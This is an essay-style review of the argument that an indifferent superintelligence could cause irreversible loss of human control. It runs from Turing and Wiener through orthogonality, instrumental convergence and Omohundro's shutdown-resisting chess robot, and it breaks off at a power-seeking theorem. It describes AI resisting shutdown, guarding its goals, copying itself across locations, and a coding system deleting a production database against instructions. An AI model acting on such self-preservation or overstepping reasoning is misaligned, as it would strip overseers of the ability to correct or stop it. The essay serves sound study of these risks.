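# Whether a Superintelligent Agent's Indifference to Humans Makes Loss of Control Irreversible

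## The claim and its first statements, 1951 to 1965

A superintelligence is an AI system, not yet built, that far outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task. The idea that such a machine could take control of human affairs and that people could not regain it is about as old as electronic computing, and now appears in petitions and draft laws as well as journals. Experts disagree about how near the danger is. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, put the chance that people lose control within the next few decades "way above 50%" if developers race without restraint. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that present systems come nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

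The full claim has four steps:

1. The agent is indifferent to humans: it gives their welfare no weight, or next to none, when it chooses what to do.
2. It has reason to resist people who try to stop or correct it.
3. It is powerful enough to succeed.
4. The result lasts.

Each step can hold without the others. A spreadsheet gives no weight to anyone's welfare, yet its user can still close it. Operators could unplug a system that resisted them if it ran on one machine in one room. A superintelligence that cared a great deal about people might also resist correction, and so escape their control, if it expected correction to make it worse at helping them. Indifference affects what a superintelligence would do to people, but whether they could take back control depends on the agent's resistance, its power and how durable its position is.

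The claim needs all four steps, so small doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each step a probability of 80 per cent, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 41 per cent (0.8 to the fourth power). At 95 per cent a step, the figure is about 81 per cent. Some of the same reasons support more than one step. The power that lets an agent win would also help it keep control, so a person who accepts that it would win will often accept that its control would last.

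### Agents, goals and indifference

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A chess program is an agent in this sense because it compares the positions its moves would lead to, while a simple thermostat is not, because it only switches the heating on at a set temperature. An agent's final goal is something it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means, the way most people want a train ticket. Saying that an agent "wants" something here does not imply that it has feelings. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) count both companies and AI systems as having goals if they behave in a sufficiently goal-directed way, and their criterion does not involve consciousness.

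A simple formula separates indifference from hostility. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by a score U = G + wH, where G measures how well an outcome meets the agent's other goals, H measures human welfare, and w is the weight the agent gives that welfare. The agent cares about people to some degree if w is positive and is hostile if w is negative, because human suffering then raises the score. It is indifferent if w is zero, or so small that any ordinary gain in G outweighs the effect on human welfare. The expectation that a superintelligence would be indifferent relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

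An indifferent agent still takes people into account, because they can supply it with electricity or get in its way. It will treat them well or badly depending on which serves G. So if it treats people well, that is weak evidence that it cares about them, at least while it depends on them.

A misaligned system pursues goals that go against what its developers or users intended. Misalignment and indifference often go together in this debate, but they are different properties. A route planner that picks the fastest road is indifferent to the sleep of the people who live along it, but it is still aligned, because nobody asked it to protect their sleep. A household robot that locked its owner indoors to keep him safe would be misaligned even though it cared about him.

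### Degrees of control

Early writing on AI risk mostly assumed that a capable enough system either stays under human control or does not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from open sources, contrasts that framing with the view that loss of control is a matter of degree. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for the paper complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum" of phenomena, with a chatbot that gets around a guardrail at the low end.

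Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be hard to reverse. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts wrote, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions to a real case in which a coding system wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The case arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it does not count under the report's, because regaining control was simple.

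Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose to grade cases on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both keeping the AI system from doing more and halting the process it has already set off. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they drew three bands:

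- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: an event that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The threshold between deviation, the mildest band, and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a United States government risk assessment. All 12 scenarios exceed that threshold, with damage ranging from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of them end in extinction.

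The scale gives less information about permanence than its persistence axis suggests. The paper found little evidence on persistence and used the same damage estimate for both axes, so a scenario's persistence score always equals its severity score. A violent week and a slow decade that do the same total damage get the same scores. Persistence also covers only how hard a scenario is to interrupt, which the paper compares to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall. It doesn't cover how hard the damage is to undo. The paper also excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the scale leaves out the case where people survive but never regain power.

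None of this explains what control is, a complaint Chin and colleagues make about the whole field. They propose defining control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw, because luck is not reliable. A person, a company or humanity as a whole has control when it can set and reset its goals, it has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, it has enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the aims of its parts fit well enough with the aims of the whole.

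On this account, losing control of an AI system and losing the ability to get what people need are separate events. People can lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. They might keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without commanding the AI directly. Chin and colleagues therefore ask who is in control in each case, and at what level.

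The definition is broad. According to its source, loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time and doesn't require anything like a superintelligence. The definition alone therefore can't distinguish catastrophe from everyday failure, but it does expose a gap in the four-step claim. When an agent escapes its developers, they lose control of that agent. A further argument is needed to show that humanity can then no longer feed itself, govern itself or build a second system to contain the first.

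"Irreversible" is just as incomplete until somebody says who would do the reversing and by what means. When a user loses access to an account, the company can restore it. When a company cannot stop its own model, a government with authority over data centres and power lines may be able to. The means have to be ones people would still have after the loss. If an agent held the communications network or the weapons, people would have fewer means than they have today.

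Loss of control can happen in an instant or build up over years, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), which applies methods from systems safety engineering to the problem. Recovery time can vary as much. If people regain control after a week, or their descendants regain it after three centuries, the loss was strictly speaking reversible in both cases, though that would matter little to the people who lived during those centuries. The strong form of the claim is that no people could undo the loss, by any means left to them, on any timescale that matters to them. Extinction trivially meets that standard. If people survive without power, the loss meets it only if something keeps them powerless, which is why later writers turned to lock-in, a point after which some important feature of the long-run future can hardly change.

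### Turing's expectation and Wiener's mechanism

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, stated one part of the claim around 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) thought that machines, once they could think at all, would soon leave "our feeble powers" behind. He concluded that people should therefore expect "the machines to take control" at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes this conclusion in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk.

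With the word "therefore," Turing infers that machines that think better than people will rule them. The inference needs some account of why the machines would act on their advantage, which his remark does not include. A chess program, for example, can outplay its owner without seeking control of anything outside the game.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, described a mechanism that needed no such motive. His *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960), which grew out of a lecture of December 1959, began by opposing a view many people held, that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it. They inferred that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could step in and change its course whenever they liked. They therefore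 dismissed the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to control mankind.

Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later, but he warned that their understanding might come too late. Human judgement can prevent harm only if people can notice what a machine is doing, understand it and act before it finishes its task. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall too late will hit it despite having working brakes and a clear wish to stop. A machine that is fast enough can pose this problem even if it is no cleverer than people.

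Learning makes R longer, and Wiener's evidence for this was a program that played checkers. Simple game programs scored each possible move with fixed weights for factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. A learning program reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit those that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could clearly beat its programmer, who had written every rule but no longer had an effective grasp of how it reached its moves. Wiener concluded that such machines had already escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

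He compared the makers' position to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. People in front of a fast machine may be fully able to intervene but lack the information to know when they should. He warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." In Chin and colleagues' terms, sensing has failed while intervention still works, so an off switch alone does not ensure control.

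What a machine does before anyone can judge it depends on the purpose it was given, and Wiener's discussion of this came close to the later idea of indifference. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes bottles that nobody will buy, and its owner is bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The program takes no account of his solvency, though nothing in it aims at his ruin. Wiener worried about the same fault in a machine that learned to conduct nuclear war from war games, since no one could survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules of the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation. He advised that when a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

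In the factory example, the damage is irreversible but the loss of control is not, because the owner has lost his money but can still turn the machines off. Both are irreversible only when the damage destroys the people who would have intervened, as in the war example. Wiener's argument from speed also doesn't explain why a machine would resist anyone. His comparison with slavery comes closer. He wrote that masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, so the clever Greek slave of a duller Roman must often have run his master's affairs. But human slaves already have interests of their own, and the analogy doesn't explain where a machine would get any.

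### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the core of his reply, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from infrequent malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise believes either in magic or in the idea that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

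This is a good answer to one fear, that a machine might form a purpose out of nothing and turn on its makers. Wiener had partly encouraged that fear with his talk of genies and clever slaves. The answer also puts responsibility on the people who write the instructions, where it plainly belonged in 1960.

Samuel's argument does not answer the bottle factory example, in which the factory has no will and does exactly what its owner asked, and the owner goes bankrupt. His premise is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, not whether anyone can foresee that behaviour or halt it in time. His own program shows how much these can differ, since he wrote the procedure by which it adjusted its weights and it still learned to beat him. His dilemma about free will does not help either, because a mechanical process can do harm whether or not humans have free will.

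Samuel seems not to have noticed how much he concedes with the phrase about subsidiary intentions. A program given a goal and rules for working out how to reach it can arrive at means that its programmer never listed. If staying switched on serves the goal, it could be one of those means, even if the program has no independent will. Samuel's reply therefore does not rule out the second step of the claim, the reason to resist. The reply also fits the programs of 1960 better than present ones, because the developers of a large neural network write its learning procedure and choose its training data but do not write the rules it ends up with.

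Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981, when he drafted comments on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been calmer about automation. Samuel (1981) admitted that computers had since moved into fields that Wiener had thought closed to them, but he still called Wiener's later worry an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged the fears largely unjustified. He also endorsed Wiener's 1952 view that the danger of machines lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener could have agreed with that in 1960 too, because an owner who asks for bottles and forgets to mention customers is an example of it. Both men expected the faults to be human, but they disagreed about whether people could correct them in time. Two decades of useful computers provide evidence on that question for machines that people could easily switch off, but little evidence about a machine that outclasses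 its operators.

### Good's condition

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Muehlhauser traces a first version of the idea to a 1959 paper by Good.

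The weak point of Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small, or the next design could take a long time. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow down rather than accelerate as Good expected. This matters to the claim about control because people would have more ways to respond to machines with a modest lead over them than to machines with an enormous one.

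Good wrote that after the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* points out that many who quote the sentence leave out the proviso. They also tend to omit the paper's opening, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He was recommending that the machine be built, on the condition that it met the proviso.

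Barrat takes the proviso to mean that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to learn how from it. On that reading the condition is close to circular, because people need the machine's advice to control it but can rely on that advice only if the machine is already docile. They might not be able to tell a false instruction from a true one when it comes from a mind far beyond theirs. The problem also mainly concerns the first machine, because Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. Docility is the opposite of the resistance that the four-step claim predicts, and the proviso leaves open what would make a machine docile.

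## Why a superintelligence was expected to be indifferent, 2001 to 2020

Good did not explain what would make an ultraintelligent machine docile. From 2001, a handful of writers argued that only its makers could make it docile, by giving it the right goals, and that a machine with the wrong goals would be more likely to ignore people than to hate them. They reasoned that high intelligence does not make an agent care about people, and that a powerful agent that does not care about them will use up things they need while pursuing other goals.

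### Uncaring rather than hostile

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study from 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a future AI would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, was already treating an uncaring machine as a separate danger from a hostile one. Popular images of AI obscured this distinction. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the same theory, took its examples of hostile AI from *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, films whose villains are far from indifferent to people.

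The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the now well-known example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. A superintelligence could equally well have the goal of serving humanity, with no wish to revolt. Humans are rarely willing slaves, but Bostrom thought machines need not share the human motives behind this, which answers Wiener's comparison with the clever Greek slave.

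In Bostrom's account of how the paperclip machine might come about, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goals, and it converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. The machine doesn't malfunction or wish anyone harm. Bostrom also described a less obvious failure, in which the machine brings about a future that people would now call desirable, but they later discover that something essential to human flourishing has been permanently lost.

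Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, imagined an AI that had mastered molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. It would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system unopposed. People would die unless the AI considered what would happen to them when it chose the new arrangement. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

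Taken literally, the remark overstates the value of people as raw material, since human bodies make up less than a trillionth of the Earth's mass. The greater danger is to the land, air and energy that people need to live. The remark assumes enormous power as well as indifference, and much of the danger comes from the power.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and qualified it with the words "more or less". On this view, a machine intelligent enough to remake the solar system could have a goal as trivial as making paperclips.

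He defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis is fairly easy to accept under that definition, because a search for the best plan takes the goal as an input and works the same way whatever the goal is. If a programmer reversed the scoring in a strong chess program, the same search would look just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

Bostrom thought people resist the idea because they have only met human minds. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, even though they seem utterly different, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An AI needn't care about food, status, company or its own survival for their own sake. Its sole aim could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

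The words "more or less" in the orthogonality thesis allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguished a strong version of the thesis, on which more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any given environment, from a weak version, on which the two can go together in at least one environment. They described cases in which an agent's surroundings give it a reason to change its own goal. These are counterexamples to the strong version but do not refute the weak one.

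### Possible minds and likely minds

The thesis is that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. A footnote in Bostrom's 2012 paper explains that this does not mean anyone could easily build a superintelligence with a goal of their choosing. The thesis is also not a prediction of which combinations people will build. A car can be any colour, but most cars are white, black or grey because of what buyers want.

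Bostrom later blurred this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by calling intelligence and final goals "independent variables", in a passage that *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes. In statistics, that would mean that knowing an agent's intelligence doesn't help predict its probable goals. Bostrom's argument doesn't support that claim. If more capable developers also turned out to be better at giving their systems good goals, intelligence and good goals would be correlated in practice.

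If a superintelligence could be indifferent to humans, its intelligence is no guarantee that it won't do anything terrible. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) made this point in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, warning that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter. But the first step of the four-step claim is that the agent is indifferent, not just that it could be. Anyone who calls indifference the default has to show that it is likely, which takes a further premise about how machines get their goals.

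Bostrom argued that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. Concern for human welfare is complicated to specify and many possible goals leave it out, so a designer who makes a mistake will probably build an AI that lacks it. The argument is sound for goals picked at random, but designers don't pick goals that way. Bostrom's own list of ways to predict what a superintelligence will want included its designers' competence and, if they copied a human brain, the human motives it would inherit. Indifference is therefore the expected outcome only if the designers are likely to fail.

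Ernest Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, rejected the view that building ethical behaviour into a machine is an especially difficult problem for AI research. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, questioned whether making paperclips is a simple goal. He asked whether staples count as paperclips, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one that could never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and people. If a paperclip has to be useful, a machine that maximises paperclips is much less of a threat. But Petersen acknowledged that an engineer might specify an exact shape, size and alloy without requiring the clips to be useful.

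By 2020, there was a strong case that a superintelligence could be indifferent to humans. The case that it was likely to be indifferent depended on a forecast about engineering, which could change depending on the methods developers used and whether training on human data would make a system care somewhat about humans.

### How neglect does harm

An indifferent agent does damage when it competes for limited resources, and might otherwise do none. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the mechanism in 2014. When a machine's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them for a small gain in its objective. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the result terrible.

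Suppose there are 10 units of land to divide between factories, x, and farms, y, so that x + y = 10. People value the result at log x + log y (natural logarithms). This means that they want both, that each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, and that having none of one is intolerable. They score the machine on x alone. If it starts from a world with too many farms, the outcome changes like this:

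| Factories (x) | Farms (y) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

The machine helps at first, and people would be pleased with the result at the halfway point. But its score keeps improving, so it has no reason to stop. Each time it halves the remaining farmland, people lose another 0.69 of value, while the gain in x shrinks. As y approaches zero, human value falls without limit.

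In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so a robot that keeps raising some attributes must eventually lower others. People give the robot a score that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot raises that score as far as resources allow.

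If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its score ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the score includes, so the state would not be final.

A minimum need not be a disaster, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Choose any level of human value, however low. The robot will eventually take people below that level, whichever attributes they scored and whatever algorithm the robot runs, provided that two things are true:

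- People need a balance. If the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either physically impossible or worse than the chosen level. (In mathematical terms, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded.)
- An attribute missing from the score has enough room to fall.

The farmland example meets both conditions if the attributes are log x and log y. If either condition fails, the disaster does not occur. If people valued x + y, so that a factory was a perfect substitute for a farm, the total would be 10 however the machine divided the land. If a barrier kept one unit of farmland permanently out of the machine's reach, human value could not end up below 2.20.

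Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the theorem with a system that recommends online content. The designer values the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. When the designer scores the system on revenue and engagement alone, total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same happened with every other pair of attributes they scored. An even split gives 5 of each attribute and a total of 20, whereas putting everything into two attributes gives about 7.1 of each and a total of 14.1. The loss is limited because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero in this version.

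The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the robot has no rivals, that it has enough power to push its score to the limit, and that the score leaves out some attribute altogether. Giving that attribute even a little weight changes the result. If people scored the farmland machine on x + w log y, it would stop when y equals w. With w at 0.01, they would be left with a miserable hundredth of a unit of farmland, but they would lose no more.

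The theorem also assumes that the robot's score never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then studied the case where people check on the robot at regular intervals and can change its score or switch it off. If the robot can waste unlimited resources between checks, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing. If it wastes nothing, people can score it on whatever they currently care about most, update the score as the world changes, and be sure of some improvement. This works only if the robot does not interfere with their ability to change its score and does not change the world too fast for them to react. Wiener raised the worry about speed in 1960. In the model, therefore, the robot's neglect of what people care about ruins them only when nobody corrects it. The result does not establish whether a real superintelligence would allow correction.

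Andrew Critch and David Krueger made the human fragility argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They argued that most of the physical states the Earth could be in would not support human life, so an AI system that could transform the planet, and that nobody could stop, would probably leave it in one of those states unless someone had worked to prevent this. People need oxygen, fresh water, crops and a narrow range of temperatures, while computers need power and cooling and can run without oxygen.

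The "most states" argument counts possibilities, and it has a similar weakness to counting the goals that leave humans out. An AI would not choose a state of the Earth at random, because it would start from a planet that supports people and would need a reason to spend effort changing it. The argument is stronger the more an agent builds. Human industry has warmed the climate without anyone wanting this, and an agent that covered continents with power plants and computers could do the same on a scale that people would not survive.

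### Whether intelligence leads to morality

Some philosophers accept that neglect would be deadly but doubt that a superintelligence would keep neglecting people. They argue that a mind able to outwit all of humanity should recognize that killing everyone is wrong, and in a tradition going back to Immanuel Kant, an agent that recognizes an act as wrong has a motive not to do it. Bostrom partly agreed in 2003, writing that a superintelligence would do ethics better than people to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. But he thought that its designers would still decide what it wanted, and that knowing what is right would not make it care.

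Bostrom's 2012 paper supported this with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but its argument didn't depend on Hume. Bostrom argued that even if some moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or become highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He compared such an agent to a man in a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he can still plan superbly. Likewise, an agent might lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts and still be very powerful.

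Petersen proposed a route to ethics that needs no moral facts. He began with Bostrom's own view that programmers could never spell out a complex goal such as human happiness in code, so the machine would have to learn it. Petersen argued that it could do so through coherence, filling in a vague goal by making it fit with its other goals and its beliefs about the world. This was his answer to a dilemma about learning final goals. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal it had all along, and if it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything.

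Petersen then argued that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves, and that this requirement extends to other agents. For software that can copy and split itself, no sharp line separates a future self from another agent that carries on the same project. No sharp line separates the software from its human designers either, so they are part of the project too, and their intentions help settle what the goal means. The designers' purposes are, in turn, not sharply separate from other people's. In his view, a machine that worked out its own goal by reconciling everyone's goals would be reasoning ethically, and the paperclip machine would settle on making useful paperclips.

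The step from an agent's successors back to its designers is easy to resist. Evidence of what a designer intended does not in itself give an agent a reason to want the same thing. Many people use contraception even though they know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children. Petersen himself cited a related objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that an emperor like Caligula could be perfectly coherent while seeking as much suffering as possible. Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and conceded that a machine with a goal simple enough to need no learning would still mean "serious trouble". Anyone who accepts his figure should give the indifference step no more than 70 per cent. If the other three steps are each given 80 per cent, the four-step claim comes to at most 36 per cent.

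Müller and Cannon (2021) argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that a superintelligence would escape human control concerns general intelligence, the broad human kind to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They thought each premise was true in its own sense, but that the two did not form a valid argument because they concern different kinds of intelligence.

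Müller and Cannon illustrated the problem with a chess computer that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described. Told to play as well as possible, the computer works out that it needs electricity and computing power, studies its opponents' psychology and may conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to win. To reach that conclusion, it has to consider what outside the game affects its task. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that could do this would not also ask whether winning at chess matters. They imagined a vastly improved Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but cannot think that some things are more important than its winning at Go. They called the line between those two thoughts arbitrary.

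The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could have all of these thoughts. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is its current goal. It therefore chooses whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the current one. But if a stronger AI promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return for a change of goal, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found otherwise, the machine would switch to protecting ecosystems because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

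Häggström treated moral thoughts in a similar way. He considered the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games won, the statement is false, so a more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe it. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the machine can recognize that the statement is true without changing what it does, because it isn't trying to affect pleasure or suffering.

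This reply deals with the charge that the line is arbitrary, but it assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal. When a colleague asked why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that paperclips would then never have been its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular. Humans seem to revise their deepest aims, and he allowed that they may have no final goals at all. Bostrom had limited his 2003 argument for stable goals to machines with an explicit top goal, which he recommended building. Developers do not write a top goal into today's neural networks, so it is uncertain how far the reply applies to their successors.

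The charge of ambiguity matters less than it first appears, because people can lose control to a system that is intelligent only in the instrumental sense. Müller and Cannon accepted that an instrumental superintelligence is possible and that, if badly designed or used, it could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage, though they denied that it would amount to general superintelligence.

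Häggström thought the moral objection would succeed only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that an objective morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any such agent that knows it must act on it. He called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubted that all three claims were true but did not rule it out, and concluded that this possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. He put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 per cent.

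Even a superintelligence that obeyed the true morality might not spare people. If that morality required it to create as much pleasure as possible, it would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Häggström recounts that Bostrom discussed this case in 2014 and suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other galaxies are used to create pleasure. Müller and Cannon also accepted that objective ethics might favour human extinction, without endorsing that view. A more generous morality would not give people back their control either, because a superintelligence that acted on it would overrule its makers whenever it judged them mistaken.

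## Whether most goals give a reason to resist shutdown, 2008 to 2025

An agent that gives people no weight might still let them switch it off, because it needs a reason to resist. Samuel wrote in 1960 that a machine can have subsidiary intentions derived from its programmer's, which allows for such a reason. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would lead a capable machine to a subsidiary intention to stay switched on.

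### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives", tendencies that he expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. His main example, in a conference talk that March, was the chess robot that Müller and Cannon later took up, whose only goal is to play. According to the transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot plays no more chess once someone turns it off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen and will try hard to prevent it. The argument doesn't depend on the robot fearing death or valuing its own existence. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the point to friends, though some adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

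The robot would acquire resources for a similar reason. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and the robot has no built-in concern for anyone hurt in the process. A later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), added that such a system would take precautions such as storing its data redundantly and spreading it over several locations, since damage usually happens in one place. A robot that did this would no longer have a single off switch.

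Omohundro also expected the robot to protect its goal. If a malicious arsonist changed a book-loving agent's goal to burning books, the agent would spend the rest of its existence working against what it had once wanted. The agent therefore has a strong reason to prevent the change.

Omohundro argued that even a machine with inconsistent goals, if it could rewrite itself, would remove the inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. Systems whose goals come from training may therefore not become consistent maximisers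 just by getting smarter.

### Bostrom's list

In 2012, Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, which is not how we would describe most people's reason for filing a tax return.

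The reason for self-preservation applies only if the agent's goal extends into the future and the agent expects to be of some use in achieving it. A robot that wants a bridge built has little reason to stay on if an equally good robot with the same goal is ready to take over. Bostrom thought that for software, which can copy itself and change hardware, keeping the same goals might matter more than keeping any particular copy running. Correction therefore creates a sharper conflict than routine replacement, because developers who shut down a misaligned system usually want to replace it with one that has different goals, and the first system has reason to prevent that.

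Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed exceptions. An agent might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it in a deal, or delete a part of its utility function that was unlikely to justify the resources needed to store it. Omohundro mentioned an agent that makes itself value revenge to deter attackers. Bostrom added that an agent might change its goals because others want it to. This could help people who want to correct a machine, but only if the machine cares about their wishes or needs something from them.

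### A theorem about optimal behaviour

Critics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell suspected that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human instincts onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues tested this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), using a mathematical model that contains no instincts.

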